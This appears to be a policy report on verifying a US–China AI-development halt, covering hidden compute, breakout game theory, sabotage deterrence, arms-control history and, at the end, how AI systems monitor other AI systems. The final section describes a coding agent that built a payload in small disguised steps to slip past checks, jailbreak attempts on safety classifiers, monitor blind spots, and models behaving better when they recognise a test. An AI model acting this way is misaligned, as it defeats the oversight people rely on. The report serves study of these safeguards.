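When satellites or informants point to a suspicious building, inspectors need the right to visit it at short notice. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and these visits only as supplements to their six layers, because a state can hide a building from satellites and inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

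Hiding a large cluster also makes it harder to run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a seabed site with 100,000 H100s. Engineers could supply the 150 to 200 MW it would need, and its heat would rarely be visible from above. But when Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, which is very hard underwater. Construction would also be visible, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

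### How large a secret training run would be

If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, takes 1,000 chips running for 29 days. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 6 MW, so the larger run needs about 35 MW and the smaller one 1.2 MW. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $870 million for the larger run and $30 million for the smaller one.

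Satellites can easily detect a single 35 MW site if its owner has not disguised it. The simplest way for a cheat to evade detection is to divide the chips among six linked sites of about 6 MW each. Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become practical, and think that even 30% higher costs would not deter a state. Searching for buildings is therefore a weak defence even against the larger run, unless the distance between sites slows training much more than they expect.

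The smaller run would not need to be divided this way. One of the four data centres that the satellite software missed had a capacity of 1.2 MW, exactly what 1,000 chips would draw. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, governments would therefore have to rely on an extremely accurate count of chips. A 1% error in counting China's 1.12 million publicly attributed chips would be about 11,000 chips, enough to complete the smaller run in less than three days and the larger one in under nine months. American companies own many more chips, so a 1% error in counting theirs would worry Beijing even more.

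Smuggling could also supply enough chips. By the earlier estimate, the servers in the Super Micro case would have contained about 13,000 chips, enough to complete the larger run in a little over seven months.

As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become worth hiding. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

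| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips, for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 35 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 12 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.9 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.3 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.4 MW |

After little more than a year, the whole run would fit in a single site below 10 MW, though the power it needs could fall more slowly during a halt.

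But a state that cheats to gain a decisive lead needs a better model than its rival already has. Matching Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would now take about 145,000 chips running for 100 days and about 170 MW of power. At the same rate of progress, it would still take 16,000 chips and 19 MW after two years, but only 5,400 chips and 6 MW after three, and about 600 chips at the end of Finke's five-year cap. Satellites could therefore help to protect a short halt at today's frontier. A longer halt would depend on finding nearly every chip at the start and tracking every new one, because a state that cannot add to its hidden chips can advance only through better algorithms.

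### What inspections can give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of designing acceptable monitoring. It must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no form of monitoring can meet both conditions. They find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

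With AI, the most valuable secrets are the training code and the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures where governments need these inspections, this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The leading country has more to lose from a leak. If Chinese inspectors learned an important American training method, that could narrow the American lead more than a small secret training run would. Scher and colleagues concede that the MIRI draft "risks leaking sensitive information".

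Inspections could also expose government secrets. If inspectors had to visit every data centre above 5 MW, they would enter hundreds of buildings that contain no AI chips, some of which may run classified government networks. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. Governments could more easily share the locations of ordinary data centres. An enemy could use this information to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

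The monitoring devices could be tools for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, both countries could agree on one simple design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. But publishing how a check works helps a cheat find ways around it. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some methods to public testing and keeping others secret, so that a cheat can never be sure of having beaten them all.

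Countries might trust inspectors from a neutral organisation more than a rival's, but it would lack a great power's intelligence services. AI systems might also do some of the inspecting if both sides could trust them, since their operators can wipe their memory afterwards.

Openness conflicts with security less for some checks than for others. Inspectors can count chips, watch doors and limit cable speeds without seeing any code. Re-running work and testing models require access to the code or the model, even if this happens inside a sealed facility that reports only whether the developer passed. A limit on compute can therefore expose fewer secrets than a rule on models' capabilities. But a lower limit requires inspectors to examine more chips and people, so a limit as low as the MIRI draft's loses much of this advantage.

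### What is ready

The oldest and simplest methods are closest to ready, while most of the specialised devices were still designs in the research published by September 2026.

| Means of checking | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Features in chips | Commercial versions, and a UK AISI pilot of confidential model testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined | Security against a hostile state; new chips would take at least two years |
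| Secure processors beside chips | Early designs | One to two years of development, then about a year to make and fit them |
| Network taps | A detailed specification from 2026 | A working device and tests by skilled attackers |
| Sensors and re-running | Research methods | Data centres that both sides trust, and reliable ways to catch faked work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long experience in other fields | Access to staff, and evidence that they would talk |
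| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Public evidence of how well they can find hidden chips |
| Chip counts, visits and cameras | Methods from nuclear treaties, usable within about a year | Consent, and a full register of existing chips |
| Satellites | Successful detection in a small test | A way to recognise sites below about 10 MW |

Scher and Thiergart estimated the times in the table in 2024, assuming that somebody was doing the work. In early 2025, most of the technical problems on Baker and colleagues' list were receiving little or no attention. Baker and colleagues knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the secure processors and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods. Together, these sums are less than 2% of what the chips for the larger secret run would cost. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build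 a demonstration of their network taps in a few months, so at least part of the delay is due to money and priorities.

If two governments agreed on a halt before the devices were ready, they could still start with inspectors, cameras and slow cables. If doubts remained about a declared data centre, its owner could switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm that they drew no power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for declared sites. But a shutdown would deprive people of the existing models that run on those chips, so the main benefit of better devices at declared sites would be to let more chips stay in use.

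## Deterring a breach and responding to one

Detecting a breach helps only if the other side still has time to respond, and it deters a government from cheating only if that government expects a response. Inspectors who discover a secret data centre a month after it has produced a decisive model are too late. A breakout is a secret attempt by one party to an agreement to gain a decisive lead. The response window is the time the other party has to respond before the breakout succeeds.

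Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long that window must be for a joint halt to hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from a future in which AI has just taken over the engineering work in AI research. At full speed, the leading country would then need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and its rival is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months and keeps growing during a halt because both countries keep installing chips.

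### How long a lead lasts after a halt

Gan argues that if the leader halts, a follower six months behind would need more than six months to catch up, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month, and copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

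T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 3.9, copying supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, and a follower six months behind closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and catches up after 12.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then used the formula to calculate how much copying they imply. With the same catch-up time, copying would account for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. Twelve months is at least plausible, since IFP's estimates imply that China would need about 13 months to move ahead.

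A leader that slows down without halting can stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's full model, the leader would need to use only about 0.9% of its compute to improve its AI models, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would then shrink almost to nothing, leaving it hardly any time to respond if the follower sped up.

The leader could greatly reduce the danger by halting alone. If it halts for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 80% to 29%. A joint halt of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The main advantage of a joint halt is that it can last longer, and 24 months would lower the chance to 7%. These percentages assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its superhuman AI. If the follower's development also stays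 dangerous until completion, a 24-month joint halt still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

### When a breakout pays

Gan then asks whether two countries that have agreed to halt would keep the agreement. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4, and expects half the control if both halt or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2.

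| What a country does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Halts, and so does its rival | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out, and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a breakout in time for the other country to resume development, and the cheat then gets only 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a breakout is worth

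3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q,

which is less than 2.5 when q is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Fairly weak inspections can therefore deter a breakout, because the cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails.

Monitoring that is enough to deter a breach may still fail to catch one. If a government cheats anyway, perhaps because it overestimates its own secrecy, a 32% chance of discovery leaves it a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

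The threat to resume must also be believable. In the table it is, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 if it resumes and 0.6 if it waits. But if racing is dangerous enough, that country is better off waiting, and the threat won't deter a cheat that knows this. Gan finds this when he replaces the 40% risk from racing with the 80% from his own scenario. The leader's threat then becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

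The risk of catastrophe can also discourage a country from cheating. This calculation uses Gan's values but is not in his paper. If a country that advances alone faces a probability p of catastrophe, a breakout is worth 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8. This is less than 2.5 when p is above 34%; Gan assumes 20%. Above that threshold, a breakout isn't worthwhile even if nobody is watching, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If control over the future were worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold would be 43%.

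The relevant risk is the one governments believe they face. Bessent, who considers the warnings exaggerated, would presumably put it far below 34%. But leaders have believed in risks of that size before. Finke cites John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and thinks such fears helped persuade states to accept nuclear inspections.

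### Why the agreement has a deadline

In Gan's model, inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they discover it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 a month, a rate at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

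Each country pays 27 × m for this monitoring. It gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will accept no more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

With a shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

The window shrinks during the halt even if nobody cheats. By month 18, compute has doubled three times, so a follower that breaks out at that point has eight times as much as it had at the start. It faces the same gap in capability but can close it much faster.

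| Month of the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value left to each country |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and the agreement is worth more than that to both countries until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring is still technically possible, but neither country will pay for it.

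Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month halt that Gan considers, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries did equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable. Plan A's second halt is meant to last five years, so it would need several such improvements.

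The longer the injured country takes to respond, the earlier the deadline falls. If it needs one month to resume, the deadline moves up to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. If that notice also applied after a breach, the deadline would move up to about month four, based on interpolation between Gan's figures. An agreement should therefore let a party resume at once when its rival has broken the rules, and require notice only for other withdrawals.

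The growth rate of compute matters just as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling and the model would no longer have a deadline, although better algorithms could still shorten the window in practice. This is a second reason to limit chips as well as training, besides the danger of hardware piling up.

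Gan also finds that agreements are harder between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement unless monitoring becomes much cheaper. Keeping advanced chips from China therefore makes it easier to respond to a Chinese breakout, but Beijing is unlikely to welcome an agreement that works only while it has fewer chips.

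### How much weight the model can bear

The figure of 18.9 months is too uncertain to plan a treaty around. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the risks come from one group's scenario. The study is a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, though he checked the output himself. The finding that a later breakout succeeds faster is more robust than the date. It holds as long as chips pile up during a halt and the frontier stays where it is.

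In the model, an agreement between two countries could hold, but they might not reach one, because racing remains an equilibrium even with good monitoring, as in a stag hunt.

It also assumes that overtaking the halted leader is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that breaks out at the start and meets no response for 36 months overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it resumes. The follower's breakout would therefore fail if only finishing first mattered, but it would succeed if a temporary lead were enough to, say, disable the leader's data centres.

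Gan assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the deadline can come earlier, at month 12.4. An American breakout could then end the agreement before a Chinese one would, which matters because people discussing this in Washington usually treat China as the likely cheat.

Gan's model assumes that every discovered breach is real, and it allows only a full restart or no response. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, which would be dangerous under a rule that lets each side resume at once. A treaty could reduce this danger with a visit to the suspected site within days, followed by a limited response, such as raising the injured party's own training limit.

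### Resuming, sanctions and cutting off chips

Resuming development is the quickest response and probably the most believable, because a government can do it without anyone's permission. But it restarts the race without stopping the cheating, and the chips that accumulated during the halt would make that race faster, so the threat to resume becomes more frightening and harder to carry out the longer the halt lasts.

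Sanctions are less dangerous but usually slow. The UN Security Council could impose them, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto measures against themselves. Finke assumes that great powers that broke an agreement would face only minor material penalties, and that the main consequence would be damage to their reputation. A damaged reputation matters little to a government that expects its breakout to make it dominant.

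If inspectors have only a 20% chance of discovering a breakout in time, then on Gan's values, sanctions after a discovery would have to lower the cheat's payoff by at least 1.3 to deter the breakout. That is more than the value of 1 that Gan gives to surviving without any control over the future. Ordinary trade sanctions are far less severe, so they can add to good monitoring but can't replace it.

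Cutting off the supply of chips affects AI more directly, but leaves the cheat with the chips it already has. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises that to only 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it copies raises it to 14.9. After a breach, tighter security around American companies' models might therefore delay the cheat more than stopping chip shipments would.

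Washington has also used up much of this threat, since it can't withhold chips it doesn't sell. It could offer China more chips in return for keeping the agreement and stop supplying them after a breach, but the extra chips would make a breakout faster. Beijing has similar leverage against an American breach through its control of rare earths, whose export it restricted in 2025. Such restrictions would also take time to slow data centres that are already running.

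A faster option is to build the response into the chips. Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key. This would immediately stop declared chips, but not hidden ones made without the key-controlled lock. It would also let one party shut down another's AI services over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel, so governments might accept it only for data centres used solely to train models.

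### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most forceful response is to attack the rival's data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that the members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed in 2025 that such threats could work even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who now calls for a pause on the biggest training runs, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

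"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else, and if nobody controlled it, everyone would be in danger. Governments would respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres and power supplies. If each expected the others to do this, none would try to build it alone. The paper called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

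A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's AI project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects an objection it credits to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, that sabotage is harder to attribute than a nuclear strike. It argues that sabotage that disables the project has worked even if nobody knows who did it. Wildeford also examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

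An attacker must first know when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested acting when a large fleet of AI systems begins to do AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a state could approach this point in steps too small to justify an attack, and that waiting for it leaves little time to respond. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic supports this objection, because it came largely from AI and no single event marked its beginning. Knowing when to act is even harder for a foreign government, which must judge such progress from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

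Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be. They also say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

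Sabotage may also be too weak. After an attack, developers can go back to the last good copy of the model saved during training. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops by choice or others destroy the programme, so it may as well try to develop AI.

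This last objection is much weaker when a country that attempts a breakout has an agreement to lose. In Gan's model, a country whose breakout fails gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. Delay is also worth more under an agreement, because an attack that sets a breakout back by three months gives the injured party about three more months to resume its own AI development. Sabotage could therefore support a treaty, even if it could never replace one.

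The greatest danger is that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres leads to war. Governments could make cyberattacks less effective by protecting their projects better, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence would then depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But if a rival can easily sabotage a data centre, it can probably also steal models from it, and theft leaves less time to respond.

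Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives about a 25% chance that such attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and that the United States would then back down. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then attacks effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. These are one person's guesses, and the first two could rise together if AI advanced quickly. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI. A treaty between the United States and China might reassure Russia, since neither would be racing towards dominance, but only if Russia could see that they were keeping it.

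Analysts at the research organisation RAND prefer to make a rival's success less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. In Gan's terms, resilience lowers the value of a breakout. If that value fell from 3.2 to 2.8 and nothing else changed, the chance of discovery needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 17%, and the shortest workable window from 6.9 to 3.3 months. This approach is less likely to start a war than threats of sabotage, but nobody yet knows how to make a country resilient against AI far more capable than its own.

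### Four earlier agreements

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret germ-weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The treaty's only remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted it existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

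This case shows a serious risk in relying on whistleblowers, since a police state can make each employee much less likely to talk. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory and needs few unusual supplies, whereas frontier training needs thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. A limit as low as the MIRI draft's would make AI more like the biological case.

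Inspectors detected North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, so it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years, until a dispute over uranium enrichment ended it. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years after the withdrawal to act, but they had no response that was both effective and worth the risk.

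India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which weakens the Washington Free Beacon's argument that an AI treaty would fail because those three and North Korea have acquired the bomb since the nuclear treaty began. The article's point that American protection did much to keep allies from building nuclear weapons is stronger, because Washington has no such influence over Beijing. North Korea is a poor model for a country breaking out of an AI treaty. It needed only a few bombs to deter an attack, and other countries could not cancel that advantage by building more of their own. If a country broke an AI treaty, the previous leader in AI could resume development and might recover its lead.

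The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was explicitly meant to give other countries more time to respond to a breach. By limiting centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium, it lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. It also let a dissatisfied party restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

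The United States had demanded the inspections in the Iran nuclear deal, yet it was the first party to abandon the agreement. Beijing could reasonably ask whether the next American president would keep an agreement on AI. The deal also shows that limits on equipment can preserve time to respond to a breach, since that time stayed at about a year while Iran's number of centrifuges was fixed. But better software makes chips several times as productive each year, which doesn't happen with centrifuges, so fixing the number of chips would give less lasting protection.

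Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer determine where its most highly enriched uranium was. Sabotage can therefore destroy the monitoring that later decisions depend on. China, unlike Iran at the time, also has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

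Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were more successful. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors watch. Breaches did occur. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was years from completion, so the United States had time to protest and prepare. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In an assessment that year, which Gan cites, the American government treated gathering evidence, judging whether a breach mattered and having a timely countermeasure as separate tasks.

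A breach of missile limits left more time to respond than a breach of an AI halt would. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, many on submarines that the other could not destroy, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few missiles. A few thousand hidden chips could matter much more if they helped to automate research. Rough equality also made missile limits easier to accept, because neither side had to give up a large lead. But in Gan's model, it makes an AI halt harder to sustain, because a rival that is already close needs little time to get ahead.

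## How AI systems are used to check other AI systems

AI companies use AI systems to check other AI systems because people can't read everything these systems produce. At OpenAI, an AI model monitors the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief reports that in five months the model checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. At five minutes per session, about 2,000 people would have to work full time for those five months to read 20 million sessions. One person could read the 1,000 alerts in about a month, at ten minutes each.

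Developers and researchers use AI as a checker in four main ways.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A request, and the answer as the model writes it | A score, and a block if the score is too high | Writing the rules and setting the threshold |
| Monitor | An agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning | An alert with a level of severity | Reading serious alerts and acting on them |
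| Automated auditor | A short description of what to look for | Test conversations, grades and a summary | Choosing the tests, reading the worst conversations, approving a release |
| Debate | A question or a proposed answer | Opposing arguments and a verdict | Judging, or choosing the AI judge and the rules |

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The developer writes down what counts as harmful, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and has another model generate examples of both categories. The classifier learns from these examples to score each exchange for harmfulness. Once deployed, it reads the request, then reads the answer as the main model writes it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Nobody reviews the exchange before the cutoff, so people have to define harm and set the threshold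 in advance.

A low threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this problem with a two-stage system. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. A 2025 version had refused 0.38%.

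Anthropic also offered rewards to testers who could get past the classifiers with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but no attack did this for all eight. The previous generation of classifiers had let through 13 attacks of that severity in 695,000 attempts, so the rate of such successful attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts.

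That improvement could be due to chance. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successful attacks on average, and if successes are random, the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%. The new system uses only 3.5% as much computation as the previous one, but it may not be harder to break. Experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found attacks that worked on most questions against an intermediate version. The reward hunters' failure therefore doesn't show that a skilled state team would fail. Like other safeguards, a classifier gives no protection once a model's parameters are public.

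### Monitors

An AI agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. A monitor therefore reads the whole record of a session, including the user's instructions, the commands the agent ran, their results and the agent's written reasoning, and assigns the session a severity level. At OpenAI, people receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes and decide how to respond. An agent can do a lot in that time, so this arrangement is better at limiting damage than at preventing it.

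IT Brief describes a case in which an agent disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this. It changed the wording, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

There is little public evidence on how much the monitor misses. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, but employees report only what they notice. A stronger test would plant harmful sessions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor finds. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual set-ups, is also outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be thousands of sessions out of 20 million.

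### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If 100 of a company's one million sessions are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 sessions correctly and about 10,000 by mistake.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
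| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. In general, if a share h of sessions is harmful and the monitor catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

When harmful sessions are much rarer than false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is roughly hc/f, where h is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful sessions that are caught, and f is the false alarm rate. Halving the false alarm rate therefore almost doubles the share of alarms that are real, whereas catching every harmful session instead of 95% barely changes it.

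At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 1,680 hours. If the million sessions all took place in one day, the work would take 210 people working eight hours each. Each reviewer would read 48 alarms a day and find a real one about every other day, which makes it tempting to dismiss alarms without much thought. If reviewers wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, they would accuse about 100 innocent users or agents, more than the number of real cases.

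A second automated check can reduce the work. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it leaves about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, which four people could read in a day. But the two checks together miss about ten harmful sessions instead of five. If the two systems tend to fail on the same cases (correlated error), more false alarms get through. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of their probe and their small language model overlapped less than those of two language models, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

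OpenAI's figures differ greatly from those in the example. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20 million sessions would raise 200,000 false alarms, but OpenAI's monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts. The monitor may be very accurate, or it may miss many harmful sessions because it raises an alert only when the evidence is overwhelming. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many sessions were harmful.

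### Automated auditors

An automated auditor can look for faults before a developer releases a model, whereas classifiers and monitors deal with harm as it arises in use. A widely used example is Anthropic's *Petri*, a free tool that anyone can adapt. A researcher begins with a short instruction, such as to test whether the model would help a manager hide fraud. The auditor, itself a language model, then invents a company and a manager, writes the manager's messages and makes up results whenever the target model uses a tool, such as a mailbox search. It adapts to the target's replies over several turns. Another model grades the conversation for deception and other faults, and Petri summarises the results. The researcher reads the conversations with the worst grades and decides whether the model has a serious problem.

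Petri, an AI test tool, has spread quickly since its release in October 2025. Anthropic says UK AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and gave it to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Companies can also audit their competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they tested each other's public models.

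A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so later versions of Petri are designed to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder to recognise. An add-on to the third version runs the target model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

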